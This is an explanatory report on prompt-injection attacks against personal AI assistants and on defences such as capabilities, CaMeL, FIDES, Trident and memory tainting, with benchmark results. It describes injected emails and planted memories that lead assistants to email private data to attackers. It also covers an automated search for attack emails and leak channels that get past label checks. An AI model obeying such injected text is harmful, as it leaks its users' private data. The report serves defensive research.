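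An attacker can learn a diagnosis from very few requests. Suppose the attacker considers 1,000 diagnoses equally likely, the injected text assigns each one a code, and each request can convey one of 26 values. The attacker's best guess has a 0.1% chance of being right before the first request, 2.6% after it, and 67.6% after the second. After the third, the attacker knows the diagnosis.

The 4.7 bits are a maximum, which the attacker reaches only if all 26 choices are equally likely beforehand. If the attacker already thinks there is a 10% chance that Maya has a certain condition, a truthful yes or no reveals only about 0.47 bits on average, but a yes still discloses her condition. Smith similarly objects to the usual averages because a secret can score as highly uncertain even when an attacker has a good chance of guessing it. Smith proposes measuring the probability of an attacker guessing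 the secret in one try, and the diagnosis example above uses this measure.

An ordinary email can carry far more than this. A 200-character reply that uses only letters and spaces could in principle carry about 950 bits. If the designer lets the assistant send only a single "yes" or "no", the reply can carry at most one bit, or slightly more if the assistant may also stay silent. But this limit applies to each task separately, so leaks can add up over time. An instruction planted in memory could leak one letter in each of ten conversations.

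### When a reference is only a name

Capabilities stop the compiler attack because the attacker can't produce a reference to the protected file. This protection can fail with a language model, because the model picks references by name from the software's table. Suppose Maya has asked for one message to the clinic and another to her employer, so the table contains "send-clinic" and "send-employer". An attacker's email can't contain either reference, but including the words "send-employer" could lead the model to pick that one.

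The attacker can then name something it has no authority to use. Capabilities were meant to prevent this by tying the ability to name something to the authority to use it. In the 2016 language, the check happens when the attacker's code produces the reference. An email is only text, so there is nothing to check when it arrives. The model later passes the name to the software, and the model is authorized to use it. As a result, the medical details meant for the clinic could go to Maya's employer.

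Participants in *String processing errors* argued about how serious this problem is. Karp suggested that a program keep a table from names to capabilities and answer "not found" to anything else. This blocks names that lead outside the table, such as a path with two dots in it. Matt Rice replied that a shared table of named resources brings back the problems of a file system. Karp answered that a capability must designate a single resource, so permission to use a whole table doesn't qualify. By that standard, capabilities don't protect an assistant's choice of entry if it can pick any entry in its table.

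Making the names unguessable would help less than it seems. Rice pointed out that a reference sent as text is a password capability, a string that works for anyone who has it. Designers normally make such strings meaningless to people and put a readable interface on top, but Rice doubted that this works when the user is an AI. To choose among the strings, the model needs information about what each one is for, so an attacker can write "the one for her employer" and let the model find the string.

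Rob Meijer proposed dividing the table by requester, so that a request from Alice can reach only Alice's part. Ordinary programs can do this because they can identify their caller. But when Maya's assistant writes "send-employer", the software can't determine whether Maya or the email prompted it. Giving each task its own copy of the assistant, with its own short table, would at least keep the clinic and the employer in separate tables.

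### What capability designers can reply

The most direct fix is to give the assistant access to less data. The rebuilt assistant, for example, could accept Thursday without access to Maya's diagnosis. This is in the spirit of Theorem 4, because the assistant never has the data the attacker wants.

*Inside the lethal trifecta*, by the security company Sophos, describes the Agents Rule of Two, which says an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems, and change things outside itself. Sophos concedes that the agents people want do all three. They read private data, take in outside context and act on it.

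A reference also can't give access to only part of what it refers to. In the medicines example, the designer could withhold all the other entries in Maya's memory, which would protect her home address. But the diagnosis is in the same entry as the medicines. Memory software that merges related facts will create more entries like this one. Storing each fact separately would fix this case if the task doesn't need the sensitive fact.

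Splitting the assistant into a mail reader and a writer works when very little has to pass between them, such as a date. Similarly, Rice says that a confined program in KeyKOS, the capability-based operating system, could have a "hole" through which it passed a controlled amount of data. Rice suggests that the compiler's billing could have worked this way, using a single fixed-size number.

The split is much less useful when the stranger's text determines what the assistant has to look up. Suppose the clinic sends a questionnaire with 30 yes-or-no questions about Maya's medical history, and she asks the assistant to fill it in. The questions have to reach the part that reads her memory, and the answers have to go out. An attacker who has altered the form chooses the questions. Thirty answers can carry up to 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion possibilities, even if no prose passes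 between the parts. Granting fewer permissions doesn't help either, because the task requires both the medical entries and the reply channel.

The remaining objection is that Maya wants the clinic to have this information, so its release is deliberate and not a case of a confused deputy. Rajani and colleagues handle deliberate effects like this with endorsement. In their full version of the compiler example, the user who submits a program legitimately affects the bill, since a longer program may cost more. The compiler's developers can mark the billing step as endorsed, so the test skips it. The compiler still fails the test because of the output file, as it should.

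Billing is a good candidate for endorsement because the compiler calculates the charge by a fixed rule. The user can change the program's length but can't write an arbitrary amount in the bill. But the formal definition doesn't require such a rule, and it exempts whatever an endorsed step does. If a designer endorsed the whole step in which the assistant writes to the clinic, the permitted-recipient attack would pass the test and the diagnosis would still go out. Mike Stay made a similar point about Karp's word files. Capabilities keep Bob from steering Alice to the wrong file, but keeping the contents correct would also require checking each word.

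Endorsement protects Maya when it covers a particular fact and a particular recipient. If she says "send the clinic my list of medicines", and that list is a separate entry, the software can copy it into the message without letting the model rewrite it. An injection elsewhere in the inbox then can't affect the message. Maya can't name the facts for the questionnaire in advance, because she hasn't read the questions. She could endorse the answers only after the assistant had drafted them, and she would need to notice any question that the clinic had no reason to ask.

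## Keeping the planner away from untrusted text and labelling each value

Rajani and colleagues proved that full tracking is safe, but it needs a program with visible branches, which a language model does not have. In CaMeL, the 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, a model writes an ordinary program before any model reads the email, so software can follow each value through the program. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published later that year, lets the model decide one step at a time but hides untrusted text from it. Both designs label individual values, so they can restrict what a message contains as well as who receives it.

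### How CaMeL answers an email

CaMeL builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model, the planner, decides what to do and never reads untrusted text. Another, the quarantined model, reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Suppose the clinic asks which medicines Maya takes, and she tells her assistant to answer. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

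1. The planner receives Maya's request and a description of the tools. It does not see the clinic's email.
2. The planner writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the clinic in Maya's contacts, fetches its latest message, fetches her list of medicines, has the quarantined model draft an answer, and sends the draft to the clinic.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and keeps each result in a variable.
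4. At the drafting step, the quarantined model reads the message and the list. It returns text, which goes into another variable.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that looks at the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. The content of an email can affect which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a step that the planner did not write. If the email contains an instruction to post Maya's home address on a website, the quarantined model that reads it can only return text. That text may still be harmful, because an attacker who controls the email can influence the draft, and a program with no policy would send it.

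### Labels and Hardy's references

The labels on these values, which CaMeL calls "capabilities", record each value's sources and permitted readers. A policy also checks the labels of whatever a value was made from. *CaMeLoT* gives the example of a calendar event, which the user and the invitees may read. The policy can treat the event's description as trusted only if the user wrote it.

A capability in Hardy's sense lets the program that holds it do something, so passing it on gives the recipient more power. A capability label only restricts how a piece of data can be used, and the restriction stays with the data when a program copies it. Maya's assistant can write to the clinic only if it holds a reference for mailing it, and the label on her diagnosis determines whether the message can include the diagnosis. Software outside the model keeps track of both the reference and the label, so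 injected text cannot forge them.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) relates the two ideas by treating a capability as a token of trust that a tool requires before it acts. This covers integrity, which concerns who influenced an action. It does not cover confidentiality, because a token for using the mail tool does not determine who may learn Maya's diagnosis.

### The two attacks under CaMeL

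CaMeL's developers wrote policies for the tools in AgentDojo, so a vendor would have to write new ones for Maya. The labels might look like this:

| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Maya | Maya |
| List of medicines | Maya | Maya and the clinic |
| Clinic's address in her contacts | Maya | Maya and the clinic |
| Clinic's email | Untrusted | Maya and the clinic |

The policy for sending mail would need two rules:

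- Recipient rule: every address must come from Maya's request or her contacts.
- Reader rule: every recipient must be a permitted reader of every value that went into the message.

In the outside-address attack, the injected text reaches only the quarantined model, and the program sends a single message to the address in Maya's contacts. The attacker has a better chance if the planner writes a program that takes the reply address from the email. The quarantined model could then return the attacker's address, but the recipient rule would refuse the call. *CaMeLoT* describes a similar plan in which a program looks for Bob's address in a chat channel and then writes to that address. A check on the address's source rejects the plan before it runs.

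The permitted-recipient attack depends on how the assistant stores the diagnosis. If the diagnosis has its own entry, the program above never fetches it, so the quarantined model cannot put it in the draft. If one entry contains both the medicines and the diagnosis, the whole entry needs the stricter label, with Maya as its only reader. The reader rule stops the draft from being sent to the clinic. A reference for mailing the clinic could not have prevented this leak. But the rule also blocks the reply Maya wanted, because the software cannot determine whether the quarantined model used the diagnosis.

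The reader rule doesn't protect Maya's diagnosis if she has allowed the clinic to read it, perhaps because a doctor there made it. Injected text can then get the diagnosis into a message about medicines, where anyone with access to the front-desk mailbox can read it. The label shows who may know a fact but not whether a particular message should mention it.

### How FIDES hides values from its planner

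Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES. Its planner works in the usual loop, calling a tool, looking at the result and choosing the next call. Every value has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a set of permitted readers. A value made from several others is untrusted if any of them was, and only people who may read all of them may read the result. For text based on Maya's diagnosis and the clinic's email, the permitted readers are

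{Maya} ∩ {Maya, clinic} = {Maya}.

The planner's conversation has a label too. When a tool returns a result that would make this label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents, so the planner can forward three emails without reading them.

The planner can inspect a variable to see its contents. The contents then enter the conversation, which takes on their label, and the policy may refuse later calls. The planner can also have an isolated model answer a question about the variable in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer lets untrusted text influence the planner by at most one bit, so a policy may allow the planner to see the answer and still act.

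For Maya's request, the planner could ask whether the email is about her medicines, read the yes-or-no answer, fetch the list, and have the isolated model write the reply. The diagnosis would have the label (trusted, {Maya}). The policy for sending mail would be:

- The decision to send and the recipient's address must both be trusted. The body may be untrusted.
- Everyone who will receive the message must be a permitted reader of the body.

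The outside-address attack fails because the planner does not see the injected text. If the planner does inspect the whole email and follows the injected instructions, the conversation becomes untrusted and the policy blocks all sending. The permitted-recipient attack has the same result as under CaMeL. A message body that used the diagnosis has the label (untrusted, {Maya}), so it cannot be sent to the clinic.

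Costa and colleagues also describe a stricter policy, which requires the body to be trusted as well. They compare it to robust declassification, which Myers and colleagues defined, because private data then leaves only when untrusted text has not influenced the decision. This would protect Maya even if the clinic may read her diagnosis. But the assistant could no longer send a reply it wrote after reading the clinic's question. It could still send "Thursday is fine" or an exact copy of the medicines list.

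Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) reports that the company released FIDES in Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026. The confidentiality labels in Microsoft's documentation are public, private and user identity. Maya's policy needs labels that name people, because "private" alone does not distinguish her clinic from her employer.

### What the FIDES guarantee covers

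Costa and colleagues show that this kind of label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which roughly means that the agent does not copy secret data, or anything computed from it, to a place an outsider can see. To test for it, we apply the steps an agent performed to two data stores, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets. If g is the combined effect of those steps, the public parts of g(d₁) and g(d₂) must be identical.

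Because the test keeps the steps fixed, it doesn't cover what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. *Trident* (2026), a paper on a related design, gives the example of an agent that reveals a gap in its user's calendar by accepting a meeting. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and network packet sizes. They considered a stronger guarantee but judged it too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

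The guarantee depends on correct labels and on where the software checks them. By default, FIDES checks tool calls and treats the final reply to the user as harmless. ChatGPT leaked data through images in its replies, so an app that loads images would need to check replies too. Costa and colleagues say a designer can do this.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the fixed-format answers. Against an ordinary agent, 152 injections succeeded. None succeeded against FIDES with its policies on, although AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three harmless cases as successes. With no attack, FIDES completed 59% of office tasks, 41% of travel tasks, 52.5% of banking tasks and 47.6% of Slack tasks. The average, weighted by the number of tasks, was about 52%, compared with 82% for the ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model,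 FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks.

CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections, which Garby and colleagues discuss. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, which CaMeL's threat model excludes. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring wrongly counted the quotation as following the injected instruction.

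These figures are from 2025, and later tests show more clearly how much CaMeL reduces task completion. In the *CaMeLoT* experiments, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. Garby and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 66.7% of runs with only the separate planner and 37.5% with its policies also on, so the policies accounted for much of the loss on these tasks.

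Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by whether the attack needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. In 97 of them it did, so separating the planner should be enough to stop the attack. The other 47 are a better test of the labels. In runs of those 47 with the model MiMo-v2.5, the attacker succeeded in three of 141 with policies off and in none with policies on.

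Their own agent, Randori, recovers some of the lost tasks through endorsement. The model that writes the program can mark an untrusted value as acceptable, but only before seeing it. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the attack-free banking runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, and in both the user had again told the agent to pay what a file requested. If Maya tells the chatbot to "do what the clinic's email says", labels cannot separate the clinic's instructions from an attacker's in the same email.

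### When the next step depends on the email

A program written in advance has trouble with anything the planner could not foresee. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks that all require the agent to change its plan. In some, a shop asks for a verification code that has just arrived by email. Li, Wen and colleagues count only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks that require a change of plan. Costa and colleagues count 20 using a broader test, whether the right calls depend on what the tools return.

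Li and colleagues ran CaMeL's official code on AgentDyn with twelve models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of them, and no attack succeeded. The lack of successful attacks is weak evidence of security, because an agent that can't complete its tasks has few chances to follow an attacker's instructions. Without a defence, GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, and 37.8% of attacks on it succeeded.

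Li and colleagues blame the fixed program, but the policies may also have contributed. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own tests on AgentDyn because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools.

*Trident* also tests this weakness. Its benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them untrusted content determines part of the plan. It uses AgentDojo's tools, so the policies that CaMeL's developers wrote still apply. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL completed 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract what the program needed.

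*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, co-written by CaMeL developer Ilia Shumailov, predicts that the loss in performance will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. That may still be right, since a better planner could foresee a verification code and include a branch for it. But it could not plan for "take care of whatever the clinic needs", because those needs appear only in the email, which the planner cannot read.

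A planner can also defeat the separation by writing a plan that is too flexible. Garby and colleagues found two runs in which CaMeL's planner, told to follow the instructions in a file, wrote a loop that read each instruction and called the matching tool. With the policies off, the attacker could then choose which tools were called.

*Trident*'s own design lets a limited amount of information about untrusted text reach the planner. The planner sends questions with a fixed set of possible answers to another model, which reads the text and picks an answer. Each answer uses up bits from a budget, and the number of bits depends on how many answers were possible. A second budget limits the information the planner gets from failed calls. If the first budget is β bits, the second is σ bits, and everything else stays the same, an attacker can cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions.

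| Design | Model | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo attack success | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| No defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 0% | 58.9% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| CaMeL | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 0% | 8.8% | 0% |
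| FIDES | GPT-4.1 | 25.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1% | 0% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Trident | GPT-4.1 | 68.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |
| Trident | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 0% | 64.4% | 3.4% |

Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack without any defence, so we can't judge the defences by the zero successful attacks against the defended versions on that benchmark. The ReplanInject results are more informative. Trident's ReplanInject figures assume that the user approves every request, but no attack succeeded if the user rejected each request that showed the attacker's call.

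FIDES can also let the user approve a call that its policy would otherwise refuse. With Sonnet 4.5, this raised its ReplanInject score under attack from 3.3% to 75.2%, higher than Trident's. But in 90% of those runs the planner had read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's judgement could stop the attack.

The budget added little to Trident's security in these tests because the researchers set it too high. Most of the security came from the policies, the approvals and hiding untrusted text from the planner. A typical ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits of the first budget and 5 of the second, and even a combined limit of 24 bits would permit about 17 million sequences of actions.

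For Maya, a fixed list of answers would work well if every item on it were harmless. Her planner might receive the kind of information the clinic wants as one of eight options, which would let through three bits of information from the untrusted text. Injected text could not make the planner do something new, but it could change the answer from "medicines" to "diagnosis" if both were on the list. Trident guarantees integrity but not confidentiality, so a reader rule would still have to stop a message containing her diagnosis.

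*Kaer* (2026) is stricter. When a step fails, its planner receives only a fixed message that the step failed. It solved eight of 14 tasks. The tasks it failed typically depended on information the agent could learn only while carrying them out, such as where the data was.

### Leaks that the labels miss

Garby and colleagues found a gap in how CaMeL's interpreter follows branches. Suppose a program sets two flags, A and B, to true. If Maya has a certain diagnosis, the program changes A to false. If A is still true, it changes B to false. B therefore ends up true exactly when she has the diagnosis. When she does, the program skips the line that changes B, so the interpreter never marks B as private. If the program then sends a message to an outsider only when B is true, the policy will allow it.

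An attacker cannot use an email to create such a program, because the planner finishes before anything reads the email. The gap is more serious if the attacker can reach the planner another way, or if the planner happens to write such a program itself.

CaMeL also retries when a program fails, but its retry loop is ordinary code without labels. Whether a policy refused an attempt can depend on private data, so each retry may reveal one bit, and repeated retries can reveal a whole secret. CaMeL censors its error messages to reduce this leak, without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also noticed a simpler fault, in which an untrusted value became trusted when a program inserted it into a longer piece of text. They avoid both faults by running the whole agent, including retries, inside a language whose label tracking they have proved sound.

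### Memory that reaches the planner as trusted text

Both designs assume that the planner's starting text is safe. CaMeL trusts the user's prompt and the system prompt. By default, FIDES labels them trusted and public, though a developer can choose other labels. Many assistants put stored memories in this starting text.

In a planted-memory attack on Maya, the attacker's instruction would then reach CaMeL's planner as part of her prompt. The planner could write a program that sends her diagnosis to the attacker. The interpreter would treat the attacker's address as trusted because it appears in the program, so the program would pass the recipient rule. If the prompt also contained the diagnosis, the planner could copy it into the program, where it would have no label restricting it to Maya, and the program would pass the reader rule too. FIDES would fail in the same two ways under its default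 labels, because it would treat the planted instruction as trusted and the diagnosis as public.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure between agents, even though no single agent broke CaMeL's rules. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies on data. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work, and one sent notifications. The coordinator's program inserted a summary of the database into its instructions to the notifier. The notifier's planner treated the entire text, including an injection from the database, as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

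Multi-CaMeL, the proposed remedy, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, with labels attached. In the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Few of the benchmark's attacks got through the gap, but an attacker who knows about it can target it.

Memory creates a similar gap between two conversations with the same agent. An assistant could close it by fetching memories through a tool, as Maya's program did with her medicines, so that they arrive as labelled values. The memory store would have to save the labels too, because CaMeL and FIDES hold them in software that runs for only one task. Trident cautiously treats anything an earlier task wrote as untrusted. This hides a planted instruction from the planner, but Maya again cannot use the address she saved for her sister.

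## Marking memory as untrusted and blocking outbound tools

If the memory store saves a label with each entry marking it as trusted or untrusted, the software can stop the assistant from sending anything after it retrieves an untrusted entry. Das and colleagues attacked this defence and three simpler ones in Trojan Hippo Bench, the closest published test of the planted-memory attack on Maya.

### One email, then up to a hundred ordinary sessions

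The simulated assistant has two tools for reading a mailbox and three for sending mail, one each for new messages, replies and forwards. The attack begins with a single email from a stranger. In the published example, the email is disguised as an update to the assistant's features, which now supposedly include copying the user's messages about money to an outside address. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, the memory software stores the email's text.

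Up to 100 harmless sessions follow. Then the user brings up a sensitive finance, health, legal, tax or identity-document matter. If the attack works, the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker. In the example, it also answers the question helpfully, after briefly saying that it has logged the inquiry.

The example helps the attacker because the user asks for the exact, unsummarised contents of the unread mail. The assistant's reply therefore repeats the attacker's wording, and the memory software stores the reply. Maya asked only for a reply to the clinic, so her assistant might store less of the email.

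The attacker in these tests knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design, but not the model's weights. They get no sign that the assistant has read or stored the email, and only learn that the attack worked when data arrives.

### How a program finds the email

The attacker's text has to get into memory, come back in the right conversation and then persuade the model to act. Writing such an email by hand for every memory design would take too long, so Das and colleagues automated the work. They ran a separate search for each combination of topic, memory design and defence:

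1. A language model writes new versions of several earlier emails.
2. A program tries each version on the assistant in a fresh environment and checks whether the data reached the attacker.
3. Another model scores the attempt from 1 to 10 and explains what went wrong.
4. Better emails replace weaker ones of a similar kind. The program keeps emails of different lengths and styles, so the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

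The search stopped at a perfect score or after a fixed number of rounds. It used one conversation history for each topic and memory design. The researchers then tried the winning email on four other histories for each topic, built from different templates, names and details. With five topics, this made 20 test cases.

To measure how long the attack lasts, the researchers ran all 20 cases three times, so each point on those curves is based on 60 runs. The rates they report for the defences are all multiples of 5%, which suggests they ran the 20 cases only once for each defence. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

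### Success without protection

These are the attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions, with no defence:

| Model | Saved list | Extracted facts | Stored passages | Conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% |
| GPT-5, with emails written for GPT-5-mini | 5% | 0% | 70% | 35% |

Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so these rates don't describe today's assistants. The GPT-5 row probably understates the risk to that model, because the researchers could not afford to run the full search against it.

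With Gemini, the attack worked about as well after 100 sessions as it did immediately. The other contents of memory mattered more than the delay. When the researchers shuffled the 100 harmless conversations 20 times, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points for stored passages and 33 for conversation history. With conversation history, all the attacks succeeded in 14 of the 20 orders, and far fewer succeeded in the other six. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a newer benchmark that also refines its attacks automatically, likewise found large differences in success between memory systems.

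### Four ways to break the chain

Two of the defences try to keep the attacker's text out of memory. One stores only what the user types and discards the assistant's replies and tool output. This defence doesn't work for a saved list, because the model writes the entries itself and injected instructions can control what it writes. The defence would also store a hostile email if the user pasted it into the chat.

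The second stores nothing for the rest of a session once the assistant has read the inbox. With a saved list, the memory tool then silently does nothing. If Maya mentioned her new address while dealing with the clinic's email, her assistant wouldn't save it or tell her that it hadn't.

The third defence disrupts retrieval by limiting each entry to 80 characters, less than a fifth of the average length of the successful emails the researchers sampled. A longer instruction is cut off or split, so retrieval may return the part that mentions tax without the part that specifies where to send the message. It is unclear how to apply this limit to a conversation history, which has no separate entries.

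The last defence allows planted text to be stored in memory and retrieved, but stops it from triggering an email. The software marks each session and each memory as tainted or untainted, and blocks email from tainted sessions.

The table gives attack success after 100 sessions, for Gemini 3.1 Pro first and GPT-5-mini second:

| Defence | Saved list | Extracted facts | Stored passages | Conversation history |
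|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 15% | 80% / 85% | 85% / 80% | 100% / 60% |
| Store only user messages | Not applicable | 10% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% |
| Store nothing after reading mail | 0% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% / 0% | 20% / 0% | 30% / 15% | Not applicable |
| Label memory and block sending | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The length limit is the weakest because the search can find shorter emails. It made no difference on Gemini with a saved list.

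A few attacks succeeded against the first two defences, which is odd because the attacker's text should never have reached memory. Gemini also leaked in one of 20 cases when it had no memory. The malicious email may still have been in the inbox, where the assistant could read it again.

### Why the labelling policy should always work

Das and colleagues prove that the last defence stops the attack whatever the model does. The policy has four rules:

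1. Each session starts untainted. It becomes tainted when the assistant uses a tool that reads the inbox, or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every new memory gets the current label of the session that wrote it.
4. The software refuses every call to a sending tool in a tainted session.

The theorem is that no sequence of emails from the attacker can cause a successful send in a session that has retrieved a tainted memory. Suppose the planted-memory attack did succeed. By rule 4, the second session must have been untainted when the message went out. But the assistant stored the planted instruction after reading the attacker's email, so by rules 1 to 3 that memory is tainted. The model must retrieve the instruction before following it, and retrieving it taints the second session. The session was therefore already tainted when the message went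 out, which contradicts rule 4.

In capability terms, the policy revokes the assistant's references for sending as soon as the assistant reads a stranger's words. This protects Maya more than the reference her assistant held for writing to the clinic. It also stops the permitted-recipient attack, because the assistant can't write to anyone after opening the clinic's email.

The proof assumes that rule 1 lists every tool that brings in outside text and that rule 4 lists every outbound channel. Listing them all was easy in the simulation, which had two reading tools and three sending tools. ChatGPT has many more channels, and its image leaks would not have broken any of the four rules.

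Memories must also keep their labels when the software merges or rewrites them. The software must apply the rules correctly on every path through the code, which turned out to be a problem.

### What the defences cost

Das and colleagues measured how much useful work a defended assistant can do on each of seven kinds of task, whereas most security benchmarks report a single overall figure. The precision of the reported scores suggests about 20 harmless requests for each kind. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with stored passages, the memory design that did best without a defence.

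| Task | No defence | Only user messages | Nothing after mail | 80 characters | Label and block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall something the user said | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall it after about a million tokens of other text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reuse the assistant's own earlier suggestion | 95% | 25% | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session that read mail | 100% | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
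| Send a reply that the user dictates | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using a memory from a session that read mail | 95% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Reply using a memory from a session that did not | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Arithmetic mean | 99% | 89% | 71% | 89% | 71% |
| Harmonic mean | 99% | 70% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

The harmonic mean is the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score pulls it down sharply. When the assistant stored only user messages, it scored 25% on one task and 100% on the other six. The arithmetic mean is (25 + 6 × 100) / 7 ≈ 89. The harmonic mean is

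7 / (1/25 + 6/100) = 7 / 0.10 = 70.

Under the labelling policy, two of the scores are zero. If they were 1% each, the harmonic mean would be about 3.4%, and it approaches zero as they do. The arithmetic mean stays near 71% even though the assistant can no longer answer mail.

A harmonic mean of zero is not always caused by the defence. Gemini scored zero with a conversation history even without the defence, because it could not recall anything from a million tokens back.

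One result in the table looks wrong. Replying with a memory from a clean session also requires the assistant to read mail and then send a reply, and the researchers expected the labelling policy to block this. The assistant still scored 100%. Either the test passed the assistant when it hadn't sent a reply, or the policy failed to block one.

How much a user loses depends on what they ask for. Das and colleagues suggest weights for several kinds of user, though they found no public data on what people ask such assistants to do. With stored passages and Gemini, the labelling policy scores about 90% under the weights for someone who mostly wants the assistant to remember things, and 72% under those for a heavy email user. Even 72% is generous, because 30% of the weight goes to recalling very old conversations. For both the heavy email user and a more balanced one, the researchers' best combination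 was stored passages with only user messages saved.

The labelling policy breaks requests like Maya's. Once her assistant opens the clinic's email, the session becomes tainted and the software blocks the message "Thursday is fine". It would do so even if she had dictated the message and chosen the recipient herself, leaving the attacker no influence over either. FIDES could allow the message in that case, but this policy applies a single label to the whole session.

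### How the taint spreads

Maya probably couldn't get around the block by opening a new session and telling the assistant to write to the clinic. If memory is stored as passages, the best match for her message is likely to be the earlier exchange about the appointment, which is tainted and would taint the new session. A saved list is worse, because every conversation includes all of it. Under rule 1, a single tainted entry would stop the assistant from sending anything until someone deleted the entry.

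An attacker could exploit this without stealing any data. One unwanted email that the assistant remembers could block its outgoing mail for weeks.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls the general problem "label creep" and warns that it can make agents unusable unless there are safe rules for removing labels. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, gives the example of a session containing a user's preference, a private email and some text from the web. If the session has a single label, it must be marked both untrusted and secret, and so must everything the assistant remembers from it, including the harmless preference. *AgentKernel* proposes labeling each memory according to the parts of the conversation that support it. That would free most of Maya's memories from these restrictive labels, but the software would have to identify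 the supporting parts correctly, and the paper concedes that an attacker could write text designed to make them hard to identify.

A cruder option combines two defences that Das and colleagues tested separately. If the assistant stored nothing after reading mail, its memory would contain no tainted entries, and Maya could always send from a fresh session. She would have to enter the date in the new session herself, and the assistant would remember nothing from sessions in which it read her mail.

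### The same defences on seven other models

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) reran these defences on seven models that were not in the original tests. It compared the defences with its own design, which asks for approval before releasing untrusted memories. The last column gives the highest rate for any memory design under the labelling policy.

| Model | Saved list | Extracted facts | Stored passages | Conversation history | Label and block, highest |
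|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 35% | 5% | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 5% | 60% | 75% | 5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Sonnet and GPT-5.5 leaked nothing even without a defence, which supports the view that better models can solve much of the problem. That support is weaker if the attack emails weren't written with those models in mind, and it is unclear from the description of the rerun whether they were. This matters a great deal because, with extracted facts, the emails written for GPT-5-mini succeeded in 85% of cases on that model and in none on GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues list one kind of adaptive test as future work, a search for emails that get past the models that approve releases in their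 design.

The 10% attack success rate for GLM-5 is harder to reconcile with a proof. Attacks succeeded in two of 20 cases with the saved list and two of 20 with extracted facts. Jiang and colleagues examined the code and found that it kept the session's label in two places. When the assistant searched the mailbox, the search tool updated one label, but the sending tool checked the other. The assistant could therefore read a stranger's email and still count as untainted. All four successful attacks showed this fault. It isn't clear from the logs that a planted memory triggered them, so the assistant may have obeyed an email it had just found.

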